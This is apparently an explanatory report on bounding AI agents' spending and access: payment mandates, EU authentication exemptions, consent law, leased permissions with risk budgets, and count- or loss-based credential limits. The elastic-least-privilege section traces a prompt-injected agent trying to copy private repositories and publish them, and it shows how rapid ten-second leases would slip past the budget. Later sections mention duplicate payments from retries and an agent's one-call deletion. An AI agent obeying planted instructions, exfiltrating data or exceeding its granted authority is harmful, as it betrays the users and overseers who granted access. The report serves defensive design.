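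This adds a useful kind of expiry, which applies to a fact about the world instead of a permission. It suits facts that an outsider can observe. No outsider can sign a statement that the shopper still wants the shoes, so if she changes her mind, she must cancel the task or rely on a short mandate expiring.

### Standards work and actual use

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Two working groups there, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are due to continue developing the standard. Mastercard is contributing to the payments work, according to its page *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. A page on the FIDO Alliance site describes the part of Verifiable Intent most similar to passkeys, a biometric step that links the shopper to her agent's later purchases.

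EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for payment cards, is consulting on a similar layer called Intent Services. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* stresses that this is a technical consultation and that no company has to adopt the result yet. Much of the world's card infrastructure relies on EMVCo's specifications, so its choice could matter more to ordinary shops than the Verifiable Intent or AP2 drafts do.

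Software for these mandates is easier to find than evidence that shoppers use it. AP2's documentation links to sample programs, including one in which an agent makes a card payment while the user is away. In *Truvera enables AP2 mandate issuance*, the credentials company Dock advertises tools that create mandates and check purchases against them. In March 2026 Fourez promised to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, Mastercard's service for purchases by agents, "in the coming months", and to drive adoption with partners. These efforts let companies run pilots, but they don't show that ordinary cardholders can already leave a signed mandate with an agent and have any shop accept it.

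## When payment law requires the customer to authenticate again

Even if a customer has signed a mandate, her bank may have to check that she is the person paying. In the European Union, this duty comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the detailed rules, which have applied since September 2019. By default, the customer must authenticate whenever she opens her account online or makes an electronic payment, but the regulation exempts several kinds of lower-risk action. The regulation resembles AWS's tiers for agents, except that its thresholds are legally binding and banks have applied them for years.

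The required check is called strong customer authentication. The customer gives at least two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as her phone; and a physical trait, such as her fingerprint. This produces a code that the bank may accept only once.

### Tying the approval to one amount and payee

When the customer pays remotely, the bank must tell her the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. If text planted by an attacker led an agent to substitute the attacker's account after the customer had approved a supplier's invoice, the payment would fail. But the code covers only the amount and the payee, so it doesn't protect against a duplicate invoice or goods in the wrong size.

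One code can also cover a batch of payments if it is specific to the total and the payees. The office manager could approve six invoices totalling €8,400, but she would have to authenticate again if one supplier added €10. When the final bill isn't known yet, as with a hotel or hire car, the code can be tied to the exact sum she lets the bank block on her account.

AP2's open payment mandate is harder to fit into these rules because the shopper signs only a maximum price for her shoes, and the agent finds the exact price later. The agent can sign for that price, but its signature isn't proof of anything the shopper knows, has or is. If the law treats the purchase as a payment she initiates, her bank must find an applicable exemption or ask her to authenticate.

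### What needs no new authentication

| Action | What the exemption covers | When the customer must authenticate again |
|---|---|---|
| Small remote payment | Up to €30 each | Earlier payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on the count used |
| Recurring payment | Every payment after the first, if the amount and payee stay the same | She changes the series |
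| Payment to a trusted payee | Any amount | She adds a payee or otherwise changes the list |
| Remote payment that the bank rates as low-risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | The amount is too high, or the bank sees a warning sign |
| Viewing the balance and the last 90 days of payments | Every visit after the first | More than 180 days have passed since she last authenticated to see them |

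Most of these exemptions allow a bank to skip the check but don't require it to, so an agent that works overnight can't rely on them. The main exception is for account information services, which are licensed companies that read a customer's accounts for her. Within the 180 days, her bank must let such a company see the balance and recent payments without a new authentication, unless the bank has documented reasons to suspect fraud.

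These services are the closest existing model for an agent that only reads. The company may fetch the information no more than four times in 24 hours when the customer isn't actively asking for it, unless she and the bank agree to more. One authentication can support about 720 unattended readings over 180 days. The regulation pairs this long expiry period with a limit on the rate of use. The rate limit reduces how much a thief could watch in real time, but it does much less to protect the payment history, because a single reading reveals 90 days of it.

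The exemptions for recurring payments and trusted payees have no expiry date. A €12 subscription can run for ten years on one authentication. The fixed amount and payee limit the harm, although the customer may keep paying for something she no longer uses. The trusted-payee exemption is riskier because it has no maximum amount. If the office manager puts a furniture supplier on her list, a misled agent could overpay that supplier by thousands of euros, and the bank would be free to let the payment through without asking her to authenticate. The agent couldn't add an attacker to the list without her authentication, but European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* describes fraudsters coercing victims in order to exploit trusted-payee lists.

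The bank must also end an online session after at most five minutes without activity by the customer. This protects someone who walks away from an unlocked screen. The rule doesn't set a maximum length for the session, so an agent that clicked every four minutes could keep a session open all night if the bank mistook its clicks for the customer's.

Businesses may fall under a separate exemption for payment processes available only to companies, if national authorities are satisfied that these processes are at least as secure as PSD2 requires. The office manager's employer might therefore be able to run an agent through its corporate payment system under different rules from a household's.

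### Seven small payments

The bank counts only *previous* payments toward the €100 limit on small payments, so the limit is less strict than it looks. Suppose an agent buys seven inexpensive items for the new office, and the manager last authenticated just before the first purchase. The bank may count either the total amount or the number of payments.

| Payment | Amount | Previous total | Previous payments | If the bank counts the total | If the bank counts payments |
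|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28 | €0 | 0 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2 | €12 | €28 | 1 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 3 | €30 | €40 | 2 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 4 | €25 | €70 | 3 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 5 | €18 | €95 | 4 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 6 | €9 | €113 | 5 | **Authenticate** | Exempt |
| 7 | €14 | €122 | 6 | Exempt, because the count restarted at payment 6 | **Authenticate** |

Payment 5 takes the total to €113, but the bank does not have to ask the customer to authenticate again until payment 6. If the bank tracks the total spent, the agent could spend at most €130 before a new authentication, made up of €100 in earlier payments and one more of €30. If the bank counts payments instead, the maximum is six payments of €30, or €180.

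Neither count depends on time. The seven payments could take a minute or a year, and the manager would have to authenticate at the same point. This suits software that can spend quickly, since a faster agent doesn't get a larger allowance. However, the rule doesn't cap spending, because once the allowance runs out, the bank may still exempt the next payment on other grounds, such as the payee being on her trusted list or the bank rating the payment as low-risk.

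### A limit that depends on measured fraud

Unlike the other exemptions, the one for low-risk payments lets a payment provider with less fraud exempt larger payments. Every 90 days, the provider calculates the fraud rate that determines its exemption limit by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. It must include fraud that strong authentication failed to stop and fraudulent payments whose money it later recovered.

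| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €500,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000, the rate becomes 0.07%, and the provider must tell the authorities at once. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It can start again after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

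Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must assess each payment in real time and look for warning signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware or an odd location. An agent that runs on a server in another country and buys at 3 a.m. might fail this test even when it is doing exactly what its principal wanted.

The scheme sets its limits according to actual harm. A company that operates a very large number of agents could do the same, giving them more freedom while losses stayed low and withdrawing it when losses rose. An office manager with one agent could not, because at a rate of 0.01%, a single €500 fraud is acceptable only among €5 million of payments. A six-week fit-out with no fraud is therefore almost no evidence that her agent meets that standard.

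The fraud rate also leaves out bad purchases. If an agent buys a child's racket within the limits of its mandate, the payment isn't fraudulent, so a provider could have a very low fraud rate while its customers' agents kept buying the wrong things. An agent company that borrowed the idea would need to count returns and complaints too.

### What the fraud figures can show

In 2024, the latest year with official figures, fraud came to about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area, according to *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the European Banking Authority's announcement of a study with the European Central Bank. The total rose to €4.2 billion, from €3.5 billion in 2023. The two authorities concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially for cards. The study also found higher fraud rates for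 some authenticated payments, according to *The joint EBA ECB 2025 payment fraud report*, a blog post from the compliance software company Silent Eight.

These findings can both be true because banks choose which payments to exempt. Suppose a bank exempts 900,000 safe-looking payments, of which 90 are fraudulent. It requires authentication for 100,000 riskier payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and authentication stops 150 of those. The fraud rate is then 1 in 10,000 without authentication and 5 in 10,000 with it, even though authentication stopped three-quarters of the attempted fraud in the riskier group.

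The bias can also run the other way, because criminals look for payments that need no authentication. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests this may be one reason fraudulent card payments are so numerous. The mix of payments matters too, since low-value contactless payments made up 79% of card transactions without strong authentication in 2024, according to European Business Magazine. Those are mostly people tapping cards in shops, so their fraud rate is a poor guide to the risk of an agent's online payments.

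A bank could measure the effect much better by asking for authentication on a random sample of the payments that qualify for an exemption and comparing fraud in that sample with fraud in the rest. The regulation allows this because most exemptions are optional. Without such a comparison, the figures support the general judgement that authentication helps against stolen cards and passwords, but they cannot be used to estimate how much fraud a €30 threshold prevents compared with a €50 one.

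Authentication helps least when a scammer has tricked the customer into making the payment. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* puts fraud losses on bank transfers at €2.2 billion and reports that customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because of such scams. (A&O Shearman gives €2.5 billion for fraudulent transfers, perhaps because it counts the value of the transfers rather than the losses.) A customer who believes the scammer's story will authenticate the payment herself, even with the amount and payee on the screen. She could do the same for a false invoice that her agent recommends paying.

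### India's advance notice

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, requires a customer to authenticate when she sets up a recurring payment mandate. Since 2022, later charges of up to ₹15,000 have generally needed no new authentication, with a higher limit for a few categories such as insurance premiums. She must receive notice at least 24 hours before a charge and can use that time to stop it. The amount can vary up to a maximum she sets, whereas the EU exemption requires the same amount every time.

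This works well for an agent that pays the electricity bill, because the customer can object without approving every payment. It works badly for the shoes, since the price could rise again during the 24 hours.

The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the instant payment system UPI, is developing a framework for small purchases by agents and a registry of approved agents. In *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, an opinion article from October 2026, Sakhuja argues against simply applying the existing rules for automatic debits. One example is an agent that may spend up to ₹3,000 a week on household goods and decides when and where to buy them. No single purchase would come near the ₹15,000 threshold, so the threshold would never require the customer to authenticate again. She would also get advance notice of every grocery order, and would soon stop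 reading the notices.

Sakhuja instead proposes limiting the agent's authority by purpose, value, time and merchant. The authority would lapse unless the customer renewed it, and the customer could revoke it in a single place. These proposals resemble the limits in AP2, but they are one analyst's recommendations, and the framework is still in preparation.

### Consent to a payment that does not exist yet

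All these rules assume that the customer has authorised the payment. With an agent, this is uncertain because the customer may give permission before anyone knows the payee or the amount. Peter Ruggle, a Swiss lawyer, points out that a standing order already authorises payments months ahead. But a standing order fixes the amount, the payee and the dates, while an agent told to find a hotel in Geneva for up to CHF 700 chooses them itself.

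Ruggle thinks Swiss contract law can accept such an instruction if its limits are definite enough. He recommends that it specify at least a maximum amount per payment and in total, a period of validity, the type of goods, and the card or account to use, as well as merchants and places where practicable. An expiry date therefore helps make the consent legally credible, in addition to reducing the risk of misuse.

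He separates whether the customer authorised a payment from whether the agent chose well. Suppose she allows CHF 450 for a flight, and the agent buys a ticket for CHF 440 that she can't rebook, although a flexible one cost CHF 445. She authorised the payment, so the bank may debit her account, and her complaint is against the company that undertook to choose for her. If she had instead set a limit of CHF 500 and the agent had paid CHF 750, the bank would in principle bear the loss, but perhaps not if she had given the limit only to the agent's provider and the bank didn't know about it.

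EU law has no special regime for agents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, which expects disputes to depend on whether the customer consented to the particular payee, amount and timing. The proposed replacement for the current rules leaves some room for advance consent. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from April, lets a customer consent to a series of payments in a form agreed with her provider. It also covers payments that she permits before she knows the exact amount, as at a fuel pump or a hotel. In those examples she knows whom she is paying, so they offer less support for letting an agent choose the shop too.

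A mandate scheme has to satisfy the requirements for both consent and authentication, and a better-drafted mandate helps mainly with consent.

An agent that pays by bank transfer may work through a payment initiation service, a licensed company that starts transfers from a customer's account. The same text doesn't allow the customer's bank to verify the consent she gave that company. If she told the company to spend no more than €500, the bank can't check the company's orders against that limit, so the company has to enforce it.

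The customer could also set a separate limit with her bank, either per payment or over a period. The text requires every payment provider to offer such limits and to refuse any payment above them. If the customer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, and the provider must notify her of the request immediately. She can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. If a misled agent requested a higher limit, it could not spend the extra money at once, and the customer would have time to intervene unless she missed the notification, for example because she was asleep.

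In the United States, the consumer carries more of the risk on bank transfers. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, federal rules presume that a transfer was authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the transfer went beyond what she intended. Credit card holders have more protection because they can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that weren't as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Britain is still deciding whether to change its rules. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), the government asked in a July consultation whether agents require changes to the rules on consent, authentication and liability.

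The EU's new regulation was close to adoption in early December 2026 but not yet law. The Council approved it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Greek news site Dnews expected the European Parliament's final vote on or after 14 December, after the responsible committee's rapporteurs recommended approval without amendments (*Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης*, 2026). Most of the regulation's rules will apply about 21 months after it enters into force. If it is published early in 2027, banks will have until late 2028 to introduce the four-hour delay.

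## Shorter leases for more powerful permissions: elastic least privilege

A bank can use the payment amount to decide whether a customer must authenticate, but permission to read a folder or change a file has no amount attached. Making riskier permissions expire sooner therefore requires putting a number on the risk first. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose ranking permissions by how much they let an agent change. More powerful permissions would expire sooner and use up more of a limited budget for each minute the agent holds them.

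Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. It is hard to apply to an agent whose job keeps changing. The proposal's main example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues (bug reports and requests), it needs only two tools, both read-only. But its next task may be to fix the code, which requires write access.

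### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

The agent always holds a small set of permissions, its baseline. Its owner sets an envelope, the most permissions the agent may hold without a policy change. To get a permission outside the baseline but within the envelope, the agent must apply to an issuer, an ordinary program that supplies credentials and that the model cannot alter. The issuer grants each extra permission as a lease, and when the lease ends, the agent falls back to its baseline.

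The organisation's security staff add a ceiling that no request can exceed. It can forbid a single operation, such as deleting a repository, or a combination. The main forbidden combination comes from a rule that Meta published for agents in 2025, which allows a session to involve any two of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something, but not all three. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction, collect secrets and publish them.

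The issuer keeps counting these properties after the permissions end. An agent that has read private code counts as holding sensitive data until its session ends, because the code may still be in the text the model is working from. Only an owner can start a new session, by starting a new task. This rule is needed however short the expiry period is, because ending permission to read doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

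### The lease rule

The longest lease for a permission *x* depends on its power, *w(x)*, and a constant, *L*:

maximum lease = *L* / *w(x)*

Parkinson and colleagues suggest an *L* of 60 minutes and three weights.

| Kind of permission | Power | Maximum lease | Power × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 60 minutes | 60 |
| Write | 3 | 20 minutes | 60 |
| Administer (change settings or other people's access) | 9 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 60 |

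Power multiplied by time is therefore the same for every full lease. If an agent with three times the power could do three times the damage per minute, each lease would carry the same maximum damage. But the weights don't measure damage. The order comes from rankings that GitHub and Amazon's cloud service already use, and the factor of three is a choice. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 would keep the same order and allow 30 minutes for writing and 15 for administering. (If each renewal interrupted a person, the best lease would shrink only with the square root of the risk, but here software handles the renewals.)

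The weights also don't reflect secrecy or reversibility. Reading a private repository counts as a read, so the agent may hold that permission for an hour, even though a leak cannot be undone. The office manager's agent would probably get the same 20-minute write lease for paying an invoice as for editing the order list, unless someone gave payments their own weight.

An agent can also ask for the same permission again as soon as a lease ends, and the issuer doesn't consult anyone about requests within the envelope. A second mechanism, the budget, limits how long this can go on.

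### What a lease costs

In the worked example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. It drains for as long as the agent holds anything above its baseline:

cost per minute = multiplier × the sum, over all current leases, of (power × surcharge)

The multiplier rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − the share of the combination already present). With one of Meta's three properties the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer checks the ceiling before it calculates any charge, so it refuses the third property however large the budget is. The multiplier applies to every lease at once, so an agent that opens private code uses more of its budget on the leases it already has.

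The surcharge raises the price of the next lease for each earlier request, including refused ones. A request adds 25% just after it is made, and this amount halves every 30 minutes, so a request made half an hour ago adds 12.5%.

The issuer accepts a request only if the current budget could cover all the agent's leases, including the new one, for ten minutes. Otherwise it refers the request to the owner, who can approve extra credit that works only for the requested permissions and the current task. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every lease. The agent can release a permission early, which immediately stops it from drawing on the budget, and can see how much of the budget each option would use before choosing one.

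Under these settings, an agent could keep read access far longer than write access. Reading the code of one public repository uses 1.5 units a minute, less than the refill, so the agent could renew that lease every hour forever, in effect holding a standing permission. Write access to the same repository starts at 9 units a minute, and the surcharge rises with each renewal, so the agent could keep it for about 100 minutes before the issuer consulted the owner.

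### The limit on total exposure

The budget also limits how much power the agent can hold over any period. The proof takes four steps.

1. The budget at the end of the period is at most the budget at the start, plus refills and any extra credit, minus the charges.
2. The budget never falls below zero, so the charges cannot exceed the starting budget plus refills and extra credit.
3. The multiplier and the surcharge are never below 1, so each lease costs at least its power for every minute the agent holds it.
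4. The total of power multiplied by minutes therefore cannot exceed the starting budget plus refills and extra credit.

With a full budget and no extra credit, the limit over *t* minutes is 600 + 5*t*. In an hour that is 900 units, enough to hold write access to at most five repositories throughout. Over six weeks the limit is 303,000 units, nearly all of it from refills rather than the initial 600. The refill rate allows an average power of about 5 day and night, equivalent to holding one write permission and two read permissions permanently.

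This limit holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. As Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, any metered budget would provide the same limit, and the multiplier and surcharge add no further guarantee. In practice, the agent could exceed the limit slightly because withdrawing a credential takes time.

### Fixing a build

The first of the paper's two main traces shows a careful agent. Its user owns a public repository, A, and 48 private ones, and contributes to another public repository, D. The baseline lets the agent read issues on A and D. Strangers write those issues, so every session starts with untrusted input and a multiplier of 1.5.

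The user asks the agent to repair A's build, the automatic process that turns code into a working program. The agent first leases read access to A's code, at 1.5 units a minute, and finds the fault in six minutes. It then leases write access. Because A is public, the agent could send data out by writing to it, so the multiplier rises to 3 for both leases. With the surcharge, they use about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes the repair and releases both leases after holding write access for six minutes. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

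Parkinson and colleagues compare this with asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes, which uses 12 × 20 = 240 units. An agent that asked for both at the start but released them when it finished, after 12 minutes, would use 144 units. So 96 of the 147 units saved come from releasing the permissions early, and only 51 from waiting to ask for write access.

The surcharge slightly penalizes the careful agent, adding about 12 units because the agent made a second request soon after the first. Asking in stages still uses fewer units here, but in a task with many small stages, the surcharge could make it use more units than asking for everything at once, which is the habit the proposal is meant to discourage.

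### A planted instruction

In the second trace, the agent summarises issues on D, and one of them contains an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. At minute 92 the misled agent starts asking for read access to one private repository a minute. Private code is sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3. By the eighth request the surcharge has nearly tripled the price of a lease, and the total cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

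At minute 96 the agent tries to open a pull request (a public proposal to change the code) on D. It could use the pull request to publish what it has read. The ceiling blocks this because it would complete the forbidden combination.

At minute 100 the agent asks for a ninth repository. It has about 450 units left, but holding nine leases for ten minutes would use about 590, so the issuer asks the owner. The issuer adds the agent's next 21 requests to the same question, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary. The owner doesn't answer. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight leases, which the agent has held for between 11 and 18 minutes. At minute 125 the agent tries to open another pull request, and the ceiling blocks it again because the session still counts as having read private data.

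The lease rule had no effect here because the eight leases still had 42 to 49 minutes to run. The ceiling prevented publication, and the budget limited the agent to eight repositories. Because of the multiplier and surcharge, the agent got only about 117 units of exposure over those 18 minutes, while the general limit would have allowed about 690.

Eleven minutes is enough time to copy a repository, and the misled agent in the trace kept all eight permissions after it could have finished copying. If it had instead requested a repository every ten seconds and released each one after copying the files, the surcharge would have risen to almost twelve times the normal price, but a ten-second read lease would still have used only about 6 units. With the example's settings, the agent could have read all 48 private repositories in eight minutes for about 160 units, and the issuer would never have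 asked the owner.

Counting every lease as at least ten minutes would stop that attacker after nine repositories, but it would weaken the reward for early release. Parkinson and colleagues propose searching automatically for the pattern of requests that exposes the most private data, and such a search should find this attack. The ceiling would still block the pull request, so the code would stay inside the session unless the agent had another way to send it out.

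They also recognise that their limit applies to exposure and not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They therefore propose that any permission whose misuse cannot be undone should be in the ceiling or need approval for each use. This suits the office manager's deletion, which happens once, and the leases could then handle her agent's catalogue reading and order-list edits. It is less convincing for confidential files, because an agent that works on private code all day has to read it, and a prompt for every file would bring back approval fatigue.

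### What the scheme depends on

Nobody has built the proposed issuer. The traces come from a short simulation with numbers chosen to make the mechanism visible, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against reading the traces as experimental results. They don't yet know which settings would let ordinary tasks finish while stopping attacks early.

The hardest condition to meet is that the issuer must control every way the agent can act. An issuer could not have charged for or withdrawn the stray token that PocketOS's agent used, because it had never supplied that token. The labels must also be correct. If someone labels a tool as unable to send data out when it can, the ceiling will allow the combination it is meant to forbid.

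GitHub can already issue tokens that work only for named repositories and expire after an hour, which matches the read lease. To enforce the 20-minute write lease, the issuer would have to revoke the token early or put its own gateway in front of GitHub.

Whether agents would respond to the prices is also unknown. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. They suggest an experiment with four groups: no prices, a written instruction to prefer less powerful tools, visible prices alone, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would show whether seeing the prices is enough to change behaviour or whether only the enforced limit does. A misled agent could also use visible prices to find the most sensitive files.

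An attacker can also use the budget to block honest work. Half an hour after the last request in the second trace, the budget would have recovered to about 225 units, but the surcharge would still be nearly fourfold. Ten minutes of read and write access to A would need about 450 units, so the owner would have to approve another build fix personally. Parkinson and colleagues class this as a loss of availability, not a safety failure. That is fair, although frequent requests would add to approval fatigue.

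Neither the baseline nor the envelope expires. The agent holds baseline permissions without a lease, and the envelope stays in force until its owner changes it. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system proposes adding it to the baseline. It also proposes removing baseline permissions that go unused. The owner decides in both cases. An owner who has left the company can't make these decisions or update the envelope, so the envelope needs an end date.

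### Earlier prices on access, for people

Assigning a risk value to access began with secret documents. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, criticised a system that tried only to minimise risk. The panel wanted the government to decide how many secrets it could tolerate losing each year and then share information up to that level, as Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004) reported. The risk value would depend on the form of access. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the panel's reasoning that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. The panel's unit of risk was one day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance.

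Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues turned this into a working rule at IBM and the Department of Defense in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007). They defined risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. The system allowed low-risk requests, refused high-risk ones, and charged those in between to the employee's "line of risk credit". Employees who achieved more for the risk they used would earn larger rewards. The paper also suggested a market in risk units, which *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2008) developed further. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp gave employees a risk budget to encourage careful behaviour.

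The closest predecessor is *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013), which was designed with hospitals in mind. Staff get a periodic budget, and every use of a permission draws on it, with anything outside their role using several times more. In one example, an intern has 200 units a week, and opening a record outside his role uses 35 units instead of 7. He can do it in an emergency, but he can't browse records out of curiosity for long. A forbidden combination can require infinite units, much like the ceiling for agents.

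Salim and colleagues had not tested whether prices would change what staff did. They wondered whether people would avoid records they needed in order to save their budget, or spend freely just before it expired. They also expected staff to economise partly because spending quickly made an audit more likely. An agent does not fear audits, but it can compare prices at every step without getting tired.

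Charging for each use would also have stopped the agent that copies a repository and releases it ten seconds later. In the hospital example, a possible privacy breach is charged at 2 units per record, so a query that returns 100 records is charged up to 200 units however quickly it runs. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies the same principle to agents, charging for each action's effect instead of for the time an agent holds a permission.

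## Limiting the number of actions or the total loss instead of the hours

Suppose a company withdraws a salesperson's permission to edit its customer records, but the token on her laptop works for another minute. She might edit one or two more records in that time. An agent that makes 100 edits a second could make 6,000. An expiry period that is safe for a person may therefore be far too long for an agent. The principal can instead limit the number of actions the agent performs, or the total loss those actions could cause.

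### Speed multiplied by lifetime

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares ways of withdrawing an agent's permission by how many actions the agent can still perform afterwards. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells login software. In the model, when the principal withdraws permission, the credential's issuer is informed at once, but the agent's copy of the credential still works for a while. The model measures time in "ticks", each of which can stand for any length of time.

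With a time limit, the worst case is that the principal withdraws permission just after the agent receives a new token. If the token lasts *T* ticks and the agent performs *v* actions per tick, then:

unauthorised actions ≤ *v* × *T*

At 100 actions per tick and 60 ticks, the limit is 6,000.

With a count limit, each credential works for *n* actions. The agent must then ask the issuer to revalidate it, and the issuer refuses if the principal has withdrawn permission. If the agent has already used *k* of its actions when that happens, it has *n* − *k* left, so:

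unauthorised actions = *n* − *k* ≤ *n*

An agent that is checked every 50 actions can perform at most 50 between checks. A faster agent reaches the next check sooner but can't perform any more actions before it.

Parakhin's simulation produced exactly the predicted 6,000 and 50 actions. This confirms little beyond the arithmetic, because the simulated agent always performs 100 actions per tick and loses its permission at the start. It isn't field evidence of how real agents behave after losing permission. Another prediction matches only because Parakhin uses a network delay of one tick, although the scenario specifies five. For an agent that checks its permission every 23 ticks, the formula adds the delay to the interval, which gives 2,400 actions with a one-tick delay and 2,800 with a five-tick delay.

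A count limit allows fewer actions than a time limit only when the agent's speed *v* is greater than *n*/*T*, which in this example is just under one action per tick. In a second scenario, a bank's agents each act about once every two ticks, with either 120-tick tokens or 60-action credentials. Both formulas give 60 actions, and the simulated averages were also close, at 29.9 unauthorised actions with the time limit and 32.3 with the count limit.

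In a third scenario, 16 unauthorised actions occur under the count limit and 2,951 under the time limit, a 184-fold difference. But no time-limited token expires during the simulation, because the tokens last 3,000 ticks and the simulation stops after 300, so the comparison depends heavily on the chosen lifetime.

### What revalidation costs and what it misses

If a credential needs revalidation every 50 actions, a task of 10,000 actions would need 200 checks, an overhead of 2%. Revalidating every ten actions would raise that to 1,000 checks, or 10%. Software performs the checks, so they don't tire the principal, although the agent may have to wait for each one.

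An automatic check can detect only that somebody has withdrawn permission. If the principal has forgotten about the agent, the agent will pass every check, and the count will restart each time. A count limit alone also never ends the authority of an idle agent. If an agent stops with 30 actions left, a thief who finds the credential a year later can use all 30. The principal can avoid this by adding a time limit and ending the credential when either limit is reached. The number of unauthorised actions is then at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T*.

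The limit of *n* actions applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 50 actions each could perform 500 in total. Neither limit stops work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may have been used to start a job that no longer checks it. For example, an agent could use one permitted action to schedule a deletion for midnight, and the deletion would go ahead even if the principal withdrew permission at noon.

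A more basic objection is that a single action may do all the damage. The PocketOS deletion took one call, so a 50-action limit would not have prevented it. Parakhin acknowledges that the limit controls the number of unauthorised actions, not their impact, and that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. Reducing *n* to one doesn't help if the issuer revalidates automatically, because the one action allowed could still be the deletion.

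### Keeping the count in one place

Even a limit of one action can fail if the issuer applies it to each token instead of each approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user has approved one transfer of $500. The agent uses a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent asks again, the issuer supplies a new single-use token, and the bank sends another $500 that the user never approved, even though each token worked only once.

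Researchers tested how often agents repeat a request when its outcome is unclear, using models from three families and 282 high-risk actions. After each action, the agent received one of four unclear outcomes. Agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the reply was lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The researchers deliberately made the outcome unclear in these runs, so the figures don't show how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use.

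The remedy is to attach the count to the user's approval and keep it in a permanent record that the issuer must check at every token request. Before the transfer, the issuer marks the approval as in use and assigns it a reference number. Any retry must carry the same number, and a bank that recognises it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the bank ignores reference numbers, the record still prevents a second authorisation, but it can't guarantee that the payment is made only once if the system crashes after the money is sent and before the receipt arrives.

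Several agents may also share a limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two purchasing agents that use the same permission, which was meant for one purchase. If both check how many purchases are left before either reduces the count, each sees one left and both buy. The system therefore has to check the count and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) uses public bug reports to document 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets for running language models. In Khan's tests, agents sharing a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while agents using a properly locked counter never did. The cases show that the problem recurs across many projects, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Khan selected projects partly for having such reports.

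The counter also has to be stored where the agent can't change it, because a misled agent could otherwise reset its own count. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency, keeps budgets and reservations in storage that the agent can't write to.

### Charging for the loss instead of the action

A limit on the number of actions counts a cancelled draft order and a signed ten-year contract equally. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems propose limiting the total loss instead. Before each action, the loss likely to remain after refunds, returns and other remedies is deducted from one budget shared by all the principal's agents.

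An order would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the order. A trusted program that the model can't alter identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, ignoring any label the agent supplies. If it can't settle the type, it uses the most expensive one that could apply.
2. The program looks up the charge for that type of action.
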